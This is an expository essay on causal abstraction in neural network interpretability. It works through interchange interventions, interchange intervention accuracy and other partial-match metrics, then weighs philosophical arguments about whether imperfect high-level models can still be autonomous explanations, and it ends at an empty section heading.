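# What partial and approximate abstractions of neural networks imply for explanatory autonomy

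## Networks, high-level models and the question of autonomy

An artificial neural network consists of many simple numerical units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies them by connection weights fixed during training, adds them up and passes on a result. Anyone with a copy of the network can read and overwrite every weight and value. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that researchers therefore already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, but that these facts don't help people understand the principles behind its behavior. Mechanistic interpretability, the field the paper is written for, tries to provide that understanding by finding a short algorithm that the network carries out.

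*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) imagines a science with unlimited power to record and manipulate brain activity, and recalls decades of argument in cognitive science that such access would still leave thought largely unexplained. On this view, the best explanations of intelligent behavior cite computations over internal representations, and they can be good explanations without the neural detail. Philosophers call this explanatory autonomy. Researchers can test the idea directly on artificial networks, because there they have the access that neuroscientists can only imagine. Usually, a proposed algorithm correctly predicts the effects of many interventions on the network but gets others wrong. It is then unclear whether the algorithm explains the network at all, let alone whether it does so without the lower-level detail.

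### One task, two causal models

One example is a task from animal psychology in which an animal, a child or a network is given two pairs of objects and must judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The correct answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs or differ within both pairs, and no otherwise. Two diamonds next to two smiling faces is a yes, and so is two different shapes next to a smile and a frown. Two diamonds next to a smile and a frown is a no. Psychologists value the task because it requires judging the relations between objects as well as the objects themselves. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not yet succeeded.

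The obvious method is to check whether the left pair match, check whether the right pair match, and see whether the two results agree. Geiger, Harding and Icard write this method as a circuit, which they treat as a causal model. A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from those of the variables it depends on. To run the model, one sets the inputs and works forward. To intervene on it, one replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, so that the variable no longer depends on its usual causes, and runs the model again. Unlike a table of inputs and outputs, a causal model therefore shows what would happen if some part were different.

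The circuit has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, and three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate returns 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. B₁ is the XNOR of A₁ and A₂, B₂ is the XNOR of A₃ and A₄, and the output C is the XNOR of B₁ and B₂, where 1 means yes. A high-level model is a small causal model, like this one, proposed as an account of what a network computes.

A neural network is also a causal model, but a larger one. Its variables are activations, the values its units take on a given input, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums. The same paper contains a network of thirteen variables, with weights chosen by hand to solve the task. It has four inputs (x₁ to x₄), two hidden layers of four units each (h and k), and one output (y). ReLU(n) returns n when n is positive and 0 otherwise.

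h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

With inputs of 0 and 1 the arithmetic is easy to follow. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the left pair match and 1 if they differ, and h₃ + h₄ does the same for the right pair. When both sums are 0, y is 0. When both are 1, k₁ and k₂ cancel out and the last line comes to ReLU(−1.98), which is again 0. When only one pair differs, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. So a y of 0 means yes and any positive y means no. (The printed matrix lacks the minus signs on the two weights of 0.99. Without them the network would answer wrongly whenever both pairs differ, and the formula that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give for a larger network of the same design does have them.)

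### An interchange intervention

The circuit and the network give the same answer on all sixteen inputs, but so would any correct method, including a memorized list. To claim that the network works the way the circuit does, one has to say where in the network the circuit's variables are. An alignment is a map that assigns to each variable of the high-level model some part of the network's activity and a function that translates that part's values into values of the variable. Here each Aᵢ corresponds to xᵢ, B₁ to h₁ and h₂ together, B₂ to h₃ and h₄ together, and C to y. For each B, the function gives 1 ("same") if the two hidden units have equal values and 0 if they don't.

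The alignment lets us test the claim with interchange interventions. We run the network on one input, the base, while setting part of its activity to the value it takes on another input, the source. We then make the corresponding change to the high-level model and compare the outputs. For example, the base could be (1,1,1,0), where the left pair match and the right pair differ, and the source (1,0,1,1), where the left pair differ and the right pair match. We then copy h₁ and h₂ from the network's source run into its base run, and do the same with B₁ in the circuit.

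| Run | h₁ to h₄ | y | Network's answer | B₁, B₂ | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1,1,1,0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0 | no |
| Source (1,0,1,1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1 | no |
| Base, with the left-pair part from the source | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | yes | 0, 0 | yes |

Both models output "yes", an answer that neither input produces by itself. The network's later layers produce it by combining the transplanted result for the left pair with the network's own result for the right pair.

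The same network fails the same kind of test under a worse alignment. Suppose we align B₁ with h₁ alone. On the source input (0,1,1,1), the left pair differ, but this changes h₂ and leaves h₁ at 0. Copying that 0 into the base run changes nothing, so the network still outputs "no", whereas the circuit with B₁ set to 0 outputs "yes". A failed test is therefore evidence against the combination of algorithm and alignment, but doesn't show which of them is at fault.

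### What an exact match requires

Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when every permitted intervention turns out as the one in the table did. Let L be the network, H the high-level model, i an intervention on the network and ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the high-level model. Let τ translate a complete state of the network into a complete state of the high-level model. The match is exact when, for every permitted i,

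τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention, applies it to the high-level model and runs that model. The two results must be the same.

The hand-built network meets this condition for interchange interventions. With sixteen bases and sixteen sources, there are 256 possible swaps for B₁, 256 for B₂, and 4,096 that change both from separate sources. These don't need to be checked one by one, because after any swap each pair of hidden units holds values from a run on some real input. Each pair's sum is therefore still 0 or 1, and the four possible combinations of sums have already been worked out.

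Whether the match is exact always depends on which interventions are permitted. If we set h₁ and h₂ both to 3, which no input does, the units are equal, which should mean "same". But their sum is 6, and the later layers treat the left pair as different. The match is exact only if we exclude such values, and Geiger, Harding and Icard note that this kind of abstraction limits interventions to states that actually occur in the network on its range of inputs.

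However, it does not require completeness. The circuit has no variable for the second hidden layer, groups the first layer's units into pairs, and treats (1,0) and (0,1) as the same value, "different". These choices leave out detail, but nothing the circuit retains is false of the network.

### Why trained networks need a rotation

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights little by little to reduce error. Nothing in this procedure reserves separate units for separate concepts, and several concepts typically end up sharing the same units.

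*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows the difficulty on a toy network that correctly computes the AND of two inputs, p and q, in every case. Its hidden units hold 0.94p − 0.34q and 0.34p + 0.94q, which is the point (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. Suppose one runs the network on p = 0, q = 1 and tries to change p to 1 by copying in the first unit's value from the run on (1, 1). The first unit becomes 0.60 and the second stays at 0.94, so the sum falls short of 1.8 and the network outputs "false", although 1 AND 1 is true. The swap fails because the second unit still reflects the old value of p. If one rotates the axes back by 20 degrees before the swap, the first coordinate is exactly p. Swapping that coordinate and rotating the result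 forward again makes the network output "true".

The rotation changes the axes used to describe the network's activity but leaves the activity itself unchanged, much as a grid over a town can follow the compass or the streets. In a layer with hundreds of units, nobody knows the right axes in advance, so distributed alignment search learns them. The researcher freezes both the network and the high-level model, picks a layer, and decides how many coordinates each high-level variable should get. A program then carries out many interchange interventions in the rotated coordinates. After each one, it compares the network's output with the high-level model's output for the same swap and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to bring the two closer.

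Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a network trained on the pairs task, with random vectors representing the objects. The network answered correctly even for vectors absent from its training. With the best rotation of the first hidden layer, network and circuit agreed on all the interchange interventions, an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.00. Alignments that tied each variable to whole neurons reached at most 0.73. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the interventions used to learn the rotation. A rival algorithm carries forward the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step. It scored close to 0.5, about chance, although it solves the task just as well and behavior alone could not have distinguished it from the circuit.

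The researchers also asked whether the activity that stood for "left pair the same" was really a record of the objects, from which later layers could work out the verdict. They found no sign of this in this network. In a second experiment, they matched a language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, to an algorithm with a variable for the relation between two words. The match was also perfect, but the activity behind that variable split almost cleanly into records of the two words.

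Restricting the search to rotations means assuming that networks store such variables along straight directions. Much interpretability research makes this assumption, but Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks for which it fails. Some restriction does seem necessary, because with no limit on the recoding, almost any algorithm could in principle match the network perfectly.

### What autonomy is

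If the match is good, we can explain why the hand-built network answered no to (1,1,1,0) by saying that the left pair are equal and the right pair are not. An explanation has explanatory autonomy if it is good at its own level and adding lower-level detail would not improve it, and this one seems to qualify. Adding that h₃ was 1 and h₄ was 0 would not help, because if the two values were swapped, B₂ would still be 0 and the answer would still be no. Woodward (2018) calls this feature conditional irrelevance and makes it central to his account in *Explanatory Autonomy*. Added detail can even mislead. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues repeat a well-known example about a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would not have pecked at a scarlet one.

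Autonomy concerns whether lower-level detail would improve an explanation. People easily confuse it with being true without exception, which concerns how often a model is right. The circuit is right about every answer of the hand-built network, but explaining why the output for no is 0.01 and not 1 requires looking at the weights of −0.99. Even an exact model is therefore autonomous only for some questions. Whether a model with exceptions can still need no lower-level detail is much more contentious.

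Autonomy means only that a good answer to a given question need not mention the lower-level parts that realize the high-level model. Those parts are still necessary. In the hand-built network, particular units and weights carry out every step of the circuit, and without them there would be no behavior to explain. But the same circuit can also run in a trained network, where a rotation is needed to find it, and perhaps in a three-year-old child. This is one reason to want an explanation that could apply to all three, including the hand-built network with its thirteen hand-set variables.

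### When the match is partial

Geiger, Wu and colleagues consider perfect abstraction unlikely in networks trained on complex real-world tasks. Researchers can hope instead for approximate abstraction, in which the same relation holds only to a degree, measured over a chosen set of interventions.

Setting a single weight, the one from x₄ to h₄, to zero makes the hand-built network an example of this. The unit h₄ then stays at 0 for every input, so the later layers treat a right pair of (0,1) as matching. The network now gets a quarter of the inputs wrong, and the results of a quarter of the interchange interventions on B₁ or B₂ differ from the circuit's prediction, but everything else is as before.

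Of the two candidate explanations, the XNOR circuit is wrong a quarter of the time, and a revised circuit, in which B₂ is 0 for the pair (1,0) and 1 for every other pair, is never wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a network of roughly this kind, and by their theory it implements, strictly speaking, the revised algorithm. But they also see merits in the original. It is simpler, and a general practice of ascribing simpler algorithms may predict better in the long run. If a larger system around the network treats its wrong answers as errors, the original may also describe the behavior that correction moves the network towards. The original is also needed to make sense of calling those answers mistakes, because under the revised circuit the network does exactly what its algorithm prescribes, and no part of it misrepresents (0,1) as a matching pair.

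There are several ways to judge the XNOR circuit as an explanation of the altered network. On one view it fails, because it mispredicts permitted interventions and is therefore false of the network, and because having to consult the weights to learn where it breaks down shows that it was never autonomous. A more lenient view treats the circuit as a ceteris paribus law, a generalization that holds other things being equal and so tolerates exceptions. Or it might be an idealization, a deliberate misdescription that serves explanation or understanding. Followers of the philosopher Daniel Dennett could call it a real pattern, a regularity that lets one describe the data more briefly than by listing them, even if some of the data do not fit. On another view, autonomy comes in degrees, so the circuit makes some lower-level details irrelevant while others, like the missing weight from x₄ to h₄,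 still matter.

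## What a partial match score measures

The network with one missing weight matched the XNOR circuit on three quarters of the interchange interventions. Whether that is a good match depends on which of several methods we use to combine the comparisons into a single number.

### Distance between two causal models

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) treat the match as a distance. Their running example is a climate model in which researchers summarized wind speeds and sea surface temperatures from a grid of places in the equatorial Pacific with two variables, one for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern. One value of the temperature variable corresponded to El Niño. The model predicted the effect of wind on temperature only approximately, and Beckers and colleagues say this is generally true of high-level models in science.

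Their definition needs a rule for how far apart two states of the high-level model are. Take an input u and a permitted intervention i. When the match is inexact, the two routes to a high-level state, through the low-level model and through the high-level one, can end in different places. The distance between the models is the largest such gap over all interventions and inputs:

d(L, H) = max over i and u of dist( τ(Run(Lᵢ, u)), Run(H_ω(i), u) ).

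If the two models describe their inputs differently, the inputs need translating too, and the definition uses the translation that makes d smallest. H is an approximate abstraction of L to within α if d is at most α. When α is 0, the abstraction is exact. In an interchange intervention, the base is u, and the source and the choice of what to copy determine i.

Beckers and colleagues let the researcher choose the rule for comparing states. A researcher who cares about a person's height but not their gender can give gender a weight of zero, so that errors about gender don't count.

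Taking the maximum is strict, because a single bad case determines the distance. When the inputs have known probabilities, Beckers and colleagues average over inputs and take the maximum only over interventions. When only serious errors matter, they suggest using the probability that the gap is at least some size β. They also argue for relaxing the maximum over interventions, because abstractions are often meant to leave out rare cases. For example, someone who sets a room to 70°F does not consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest to reach that average. A researcher can therefore assign a probability to each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention and average over those as well.

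### Three choices behind a score

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues put such measures into one formula:

S over i ~ P of [ Sim( τ(Run(Lᵢ)), Run(H_ω(i)) ) ].

Sim compares the two states and returns a number, P is a probability distribution over interventions, and S is a statistic, such as the average, that summarizes the results as one number. Each intervention i includes the choice of input.

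A small example in the same paper shows how much the score depends on these choices. The low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the high-level model adds only multiples of ten. The translation between them rounds every number down to the nearest ten. For 12 + 13, adding first and rounding first both give 20. For 17 + 18, adding first gives 35, which rounds down to 30, but rounding first gives 10 + 10, which is 20. The results differ whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, and the difference is always 10. If Sim is the size of the difference and S is the average, the score is 4.5, the figure Geiger and colleagues give. If S is the maximum instead, the score is 10. If Sim only records whether the results are equal, the two models agree 55% of the time.

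Interchange intervention accuracy is one setting of the three choices. Let Sim be 1 when the two states have the same output and 0 when they don't, let P range over interchange interventions, and let S be the expected value. The formula becomes

IIA = E over i ~ P of [ 1( out(τ(Run(Lᵢ))) = out(Run(H_ω(i))) ) ],

where out( ) reads off the output and 1( ) is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 if not. The expected value of something that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. IIA is therefore the probability that network and high-level model give the same answer after a randomly chosen swap. With N equally likely swaps of which k agree, it is k/N. If base and source are always the same input, every swap puts back the values that were already there, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, with the high-level model's answers as the standard.

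Geiger and colleagues leave the three choices open because they think the right measure of faithfulness depends on the use. They suggest that safety might require a perfectly faithful interpretation for some kinds of input, while perfect faithfulness matters less for others.

### Perfect answers and an IIA of 81.25%

The measure itself comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, who illustrate it with a tiny network for the AND of two inputs. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and there are two hidden units:

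v₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, v₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂.

The network outputs "true" if v₁ + v₂ − 1 is above zero. That sum is 0.05 when both inputs are true and at most −0.45 otherwise, so the network is correct on all four inputs. The high-level model has a variable V₁ that copies the first input, a variable V₂ that copies the second, and an output that is true when both variables are true. The alignment pairs V₁ with v₁ and V₂ with v₂.

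Now suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and V₁ is swapped. In the high-level model, V₁ becomes true and V₂ is already true, so the output is "true". In the network, v₁ takes the value 0.45 from the source and v₂ keeps 0.5 from the base. The sum is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so the network outputs "false".

The weights of 0.05 cause the failure. They pass a little of each input to the other input's hidden unit. When both inputs really are true, these small contributions raise the total from 0.95 to 1.05, which is enough to reach 1. The swap produces a state that no input produces, in which both units have their main signal but lack the small contributions, so the total stays at 0.95.

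With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, there are 32 swaps. Six fail, four of them by giving exactly zero, which counts as false, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. Other measures give different figures for this network. If any mismatch counts as a gap of 1, the worst-case distance is 1. Averaging over the four bases and taking the worst intervention, as Beckers and colleagues do for inputs with probabilities, gives 0.5, because copying v₁ from (true, false) produces the wrong answer for two of the four bases.

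The 2022 paper then trains the network on the failed swap. One update raises the IIA to 100% without changing the answers to the four inputs. The paper also concludes more generally that the higher the IIA, the more justified one is in reasoning with the high-level model in place of the network. This is reasonable when comparing two scores from the same test, but it is much less clear how far a given score by itself justifies doing so.

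### Chance baselines

In 24 of the 32 swaps on the AND network, the high-level model outputs "false". A network that always output "false" would therefore agree with it 75% of the time, and so would a correct network in which the swap had no effect. Against that baseline, the AND network's 81.25% agreement is weak. It gets only two of the eight swaps that should give "true" right, and in both the source and base are the same input, so the swap changes nothing. In the other six, the source and base differ, and the network gets all of them wrong.

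A simple correction is to ask how far a score has come from the baseline c towards perfect:

(IIA − c) / (1 − c).

For the AND network, this is 6.25/25, or a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. When the correct answers are half yes and half no, guessing scores 50%, so an IIA of 78% is (0.78 − 0.5)/0.5 = 56% of the way. With ten equally common answers, the same IIA would be about 76% of the way.

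A wrong alignment can still score well above chance. When B₁ is aligned with h₁ alone in the hand-built network, swaps of B₁ give the circuit's answer for 68.75% of all base and source combinations, because h₁ responds to one of the two ways the left pair can differ.

The baseline also depends on how the tester chooses the sources. In the pairs task, a random source has the same value of B₁ as the base half the time, and then the swap should change nothing. If the tester picked sources so that 80% of the swaps should change nothing, a correct network would score 80% even if the swapped units played no part in the task.

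### Coarse outputs and compounding errors

IIA compares outputs, so it can miss large disagreements when the outputs are coarse. Suppose a network adds two digits and its total is always one too high. If the output is the total, the network never agrees with ordinary addition. But if the output is only whether the total is 10 or more, they disagree only when the true total is 9. This happens for 10 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the agreement is 90%. The same problem arises with language models, because they produce a probability for every possible next word and researchers often keep only the most probable one. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% then counts the same as one that gives it 99%. Sim can catch such differences by comparing the probabilities themselves.

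A high-level model can have zero error simply because it is very coarse. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) imagine a laboratory that has a causal model of smoking and lung cancer and wants a simpler one. A model with two variables, smoking and health, has an error of about 0.385 on their measure of consistency. A model with one variable has an error of zero because it contains no causal relations to get wrong, but it also carries no information. They therefore propose measuring information loss as well as consistency.

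Errors can also build up across the steps of an algorithm. The original definition of IIA tests one intermediate variable at a time. Suppose an algorithm has five consecutive steps, each step matches the network 95% of the time, and a failure at any step makes the answer wrong. If the failures are independent, the whole algorithm matches about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The figure can range from 75%, if no two steps ever fail together, to 95%, if all five fail in the same cases.

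Errors can also cancel out. In the XNOR circuit, reversing both B₁ and B₂ leaves the answer unchanged, so a network that got both wrong would still agree with the circuit. Testing how the steps combine requires swapping several variables together, from different sources.

### Three networks that score 90%

Suppose we train three networks on the pairs task and test each against the XNOR circuit with the same 1,000 interchange interventions. Each network matches the circuit on 900 of them.

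The first abstraction's 100 failures are scattered at random, at a rate of about 10% on every kind of input. The second fails only when the base contains pictures of faces. Faces appear in 20% of both the tests and ordinary inputs, and half of the tests with faces fail. The third fails exactly when the base contains one particular symbol. The symbol appears in one ordinary input in 10,000, but the testers suspected it would cause failures and put it in 100 of the 1,000 tests.

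| Where the network fails | IIA on the tests | IIA on ordinary inputs | IIA on the worst kind of input | Worst single swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 90% | 90% | about 90% | fails |
| On half of the inputs with faces | 90% | 90% | 50% | fails |
| On every input with the rare symbol | 90% | 99.99% | 0% | fails |

The network with the rare symbol is the best match of the three when scores are averaged over ordinary inputs. It ranks last when each network is scored on its worst kind of input, and the network with random failures ranks first. The strictest measure, the worst single swap, gives every imperfect network the same score when Sim is only 0 or 1, so it can't rank the three. A worst-case measure is informative only if the gaps vary in size or if one first averages within groups of inputs. Zennaro and colleagues use the worst case by default because it is robust, but allow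 the mean where it suits the purpose better.

Neither ranking shows which network the circuit explains best. For the network with the rare symbol, adding one condition makes the circuit an exact account. For the network that fails on faces, leaving out a fifth of the inputs does the same, which is one reason to divide inputs by where a high-level model fits. No such repair works for the network that fails at random, because one could predict its failures only by listing them or examining the weights. Yet its score on its worst kind of input is higher than the other networks' scores on theirs.

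### Testing the metrics on systems with known structure

Such measures are hard to check on trained networks because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) therefore assembled ten simulated systems whose correct explanations they knew. They paired a gas of simulated particles with the gas laws, and a population of individual predators and prey with the standard equations for their numbers. Other systems included a transistor-level simulation of the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, and a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) whose weights a compiler generated from a known program. For each system, they built the alignment by hand, along with broken versions in which the explanation no longer held.

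They then ran more than thirty metrics on the correct and the broken explanations. After scaling, a metric was supposed to give an error of at most 0.10 to a correct explanation and at least 0.15 to a broken one. Some metrics compare only outputs, some compare how outputs respond to changed inputs, some measure what information the internal states contain, and some use interventions on the internal parts. Many metrics worked only for certain systems. Several, including those based on information theory, gave large errors even to correct explanations. The metrics based on causal abstraction separated correct from broken explanations most reliably.

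Six smaller tests were harder because the broken explanation either looked the same as the correct one to an observer or failed only under particular interventions. Méloux and colleagues ran every metric 100 times on both versions and checked whether the scores differed significantly. The IIA scores did in two of the six tests. Méloux and colleagues point out that IIA compares only outputs, so intermediate variables can violate the abstraction even when the score is perfect.

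Their own metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six faults. It averages the gap between the two models over sampled interventions, which may set several variables at once. It also puts random values into the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, which should change nothing if those parts are irrelevant. Without this check, the metric missed two faults, one of which was a hidden variable that influenced the parts the explanation included.

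This check requires deciding which omitted parts are intermediate steps and which are supposed to do nothing. The XNOR circuit, for example, has no variable for the second hidden layer of the hand-built network, but that layer carries the result from B₁ and B₂ to the output. Random values there would change the answer, even though the match is exact. Méloux and colleagues allow for this by declaring some variables internal. In their main benchmark, only the logic circuit and a gene network contain parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, so the evidence for the check comes mostly from the six small tests.

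The study is good evidence that IIA can miss real faults, but weaker evidence that CAE would catch them in practice. Méloux and colleagues designed both the metric and the tests, and none of the systems tested is a trained neural network. CAE also takes the alignment as given, so it offers limited protection against an alignment flexible enough to make a wrong algorithm fit.

CAE, as they use it, is an average like IIA, so it can also hide rare faults. For most systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough to tell a broken explanation from a correct one, but rare faults took more. In an experiment with the compiled transformers, which rank the items in a sequence, the broken explanation was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. This happens one time in n for a sequence of length n, and finding the fault with 95% reliability took about 2.5n interventions, however large the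 transformer was. In general, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the fault. If the testers had not suspected the symbol that appears in one input in 10,000, they would have needed about 30,000 random swaps for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and the IIA would still have rounded to 100%.

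## The view that an imperfect match refutes autonomy

On the strictest view, it makes little difference whether a high-level model matches a network on 75% of interchange interventions or on 99.99%. A single permitted intervention that turns out differently from the prediction shows that the model is false of the network, and a false model can't be an explanation that stands without lower-level detail. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a similar claim about simplified explanations of opaque models in general. Written out for high-level models of networks, the argument has four premises:

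1. An explanation is autonomous only if it gets the causal structure right at its own level.
2. A high-level model that matches a network imperfectly mispredicts some permitted interventions, so it gets that structure wrong.
3. Only the lower level can explain those errors.
4. If the lower level explains the errors, it also does the explaining where the high-level model succeeds.

The conclusion is that the high-level model does not autonomously explain anything the network does. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to imply this. Premises 3 and 4 imply it independently, and they also imply that the high-level model is at best a convenient summary of what the weights and activations explain. A defender of autonomy therefore has to answer both pairs of premises.

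Premise 2 is the least controversial, but it assumes that we have the right alignment and the right set of permitted interventions. A failed swap counts against the algorithm only if the alignment is right, and the number of failed swaps depends on which interventions we permit. Given both assumptions, a model that mispredicts the results of permitted interventions is wrong about causal structure almost by definition. The other three premises need more support, and philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued for parts of them since the 1980s.

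### Rules that only approximate

The clearest source of Premise 3 is the debate over connectionism, the study of cognition using networks of simple units. The rival symbolic approach held that thinking consists of applying rules to symbols that stand for ordinary concepts, so a network could at most be the hardware on which the rules run. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejected this view for perception, fluent speech and other skills that people exercise without consciously following instructions. He proposed that a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, each of which takes part in many such patterns. Simple equations describe the units exactly, but researchers can usually only approximate the interactions between whole patterns. Any description in terms of concepts will therefore be incomplete, informal or imprecise.

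One of Smolensky's examples is the past tense. A young child reliably says "went", and later starts saying "goed". If the child had stored a rule that the past tense of "go" is "went", losing it would be odd, and a symbolic account has to add that a second rule, "add -ed", for some reason takes precedence. He points instead to a network model by David Rumelhart and James McClelland, in which the same connections handle all the verbs. The model produces "went" while its vocabulary is small and mostly irregular. When many regular verbs are added, strong connections favoring "-ed" overwhelm the old ones, and it takes much more practice to add connections that cancel the ending for irregular verbs. The connections explain what the rules alone cannot, which is why the exception disappears and later returns.

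Smolensky also states a principle about exact prediction that might seem to support premise 4. To predict behavior, he says, one can ignore every level below the highest one that allows an exact description. The weights and activations of an artificial network allow such a description, so we can ignore the chips that run the network, but we can't ignore the weights unless some higher-level description is also exact. However, an explanation can answer the question someone asked without predicting everything else.

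Smolensky writes that accurate explanations of intuitive behavior require going down to the units. But he compares symbolic and connectionist models to classical and quantum mechanics, and thinks connectionist theory should work out where the symbolic approximation is valid and why. In a line the psychologist Gregory Stone quotes in his commentary on the article, Smolensky says that a successful lower-level theory usually adds to the theories above it rather than replacing them. McCarthy (1987), in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, took him to be conjecturing that the symbolic level is not self-sufficient, especially where intuition matters, which is a much weaker claim than that the symbolic level explains nothing. Smolensky also expects the level of units to only approximate the brain, so if inexactness destroyed autonomy, connectionist explanations of human thought would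 lose theirs too.

### From false theories to things that do not exist

In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, the philosopher Stephen Stich drew a harsher conclusion from the same article. He read Smolensky as claiming that only the level of units has real laws, meaning laws that have no exceptions and would still have held in other circumstances. If that is right, Stich argued, symbolic theories are false and the symbols they posit do not exist.

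Inexactness supports only the claim that the theories are false. Stich says that classical mechanics is false too, while granting that it has many virtues. Premise 1 would require that a false theory with many virtues explain nothing, and he does not argue for that. Showing that symbols do not exist takes a further argument, because a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist, as astronomy before Copernicus was about the planets. Caloric, the fluid that Lavoisier thought caused heat, does not exist, because nothing in the later theory of molecular motion resembles it. Stich admits that there is no accepted test for distinguishing the two kinds of case. He classes symbols with caloric because a symbolic system can add or remove them one at a time, whereas teaching a network a single new fact changes weights throughout.

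In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network with four hidden units to judge sixteen propositions, such as "dogs have fur" (true) and "fish have legs" (false). The network also correctly judged "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which were not in its training. They then trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions plus "fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no part of the second corresponded to the added proposition.

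Everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate causes. Suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service. He might infer from either belief that the butler is lying, and there is normally a fact about which one he used. Ramsey and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask which of the propositions stored in their networks was used. They conclude that if networks of this type are the right account of human memory, beliefs do not exist. They take no position on whether that account is right.

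Ramsey and colleagues' argument also has little to do with approximation. The networks judge every training proposition correctly, so the difficulty is that individual beliefs don't align with parts of the network. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden encoding with a separate state for each proposition would seriously undermine their case, but they think it is up to critics to show that one is likely.

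Geiger, Wu and colleagues found related evidence in their network for the pairs task, where a rotation revealed a separate set of coordinates for "left pair the same". This only partly answers Ramsey and colleagues, who refuse to identify beliefs with patterns of activity because a belief can last for years and a pattern lasts only as long as the network is processing its input. The rotated coordinates belong to such a pattern. They show that a network with distributed coding can have separate, causally active steps in a computation, which is all the XNOR circuit requires, but they don't show that it has separately stored beliefs.

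### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

Premise 1 doesn't specify what it takes to get causal structure right. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribes it, only if the model's elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism behind the phenomenon. The model's variables should correspond to the mechanism's components, activities or properties, and the mathematical relations between variables should correspond to causal relations between those parts. One model they discuss subtracts a wide bell curve from a narrow one to describe how a cell early in the visual system responds to light. Such a formula can fit the recordings well without specifying what in the visual system does the subtracting.

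An alignment is a mapping of this kind, and interchange interventions test whether it is plausible. The XNOR circuit still maps well onto the network from the first section that lost its weight from x₄ to h₄. B₁ depends on the left pair, and the output depends on B₁ and B₂, exactly as the circuit requires. The only error is in the step from the right pair to B₂, and it occurs only when that pair is (0,1).

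Kaplan and Craver ask for a plausible mapping, not a perfect one. In a companion piece, *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* (2011), Kaplan writes that computational models explain "to the extent that" they describe the responsible mechanisms. By that standard, the circuit explains much of what the altered network does, despite its one bad step.

Kaplan and Craver's demand for a mapping makes a high-level explanation depend on facts about the lower level, but adding the details of the mapping need not improve the explanation. Critics also attribute to them the claim that a model explains more as it includes more mechanistic detail. If that claim is true, no high-level model is autonomous, however well it matches the lower level, and the argument from imperfection is unnecessary.

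Several philosophers reject the mapping demand. In *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, Weiskopf (2011) argues that psychological models of object recognition and categorization meet the standards for explanation without being mechanistic. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Egan (2017) defends explanations that cite the mathematical function a system computes, even when the model does not map transparently onto known neural mechanisms. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2014) argues that a model from neuroscience itself provides an explanation that does not fit the mechanist framework.

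None of this justifies a model that makes wrong predictions. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, for example, argues that a psychological model can be complete without any mapping to a neural one, but only if it describes its own domain accurately and can explain what happens there. This condition is premise 1 with "sufficiently accurate" in place of "exact", the word the refutation depends on. Rejecting the demand for a mapping therefore leaves open how accurate a high-level model has to be.

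### A patched circuit that matches exactly

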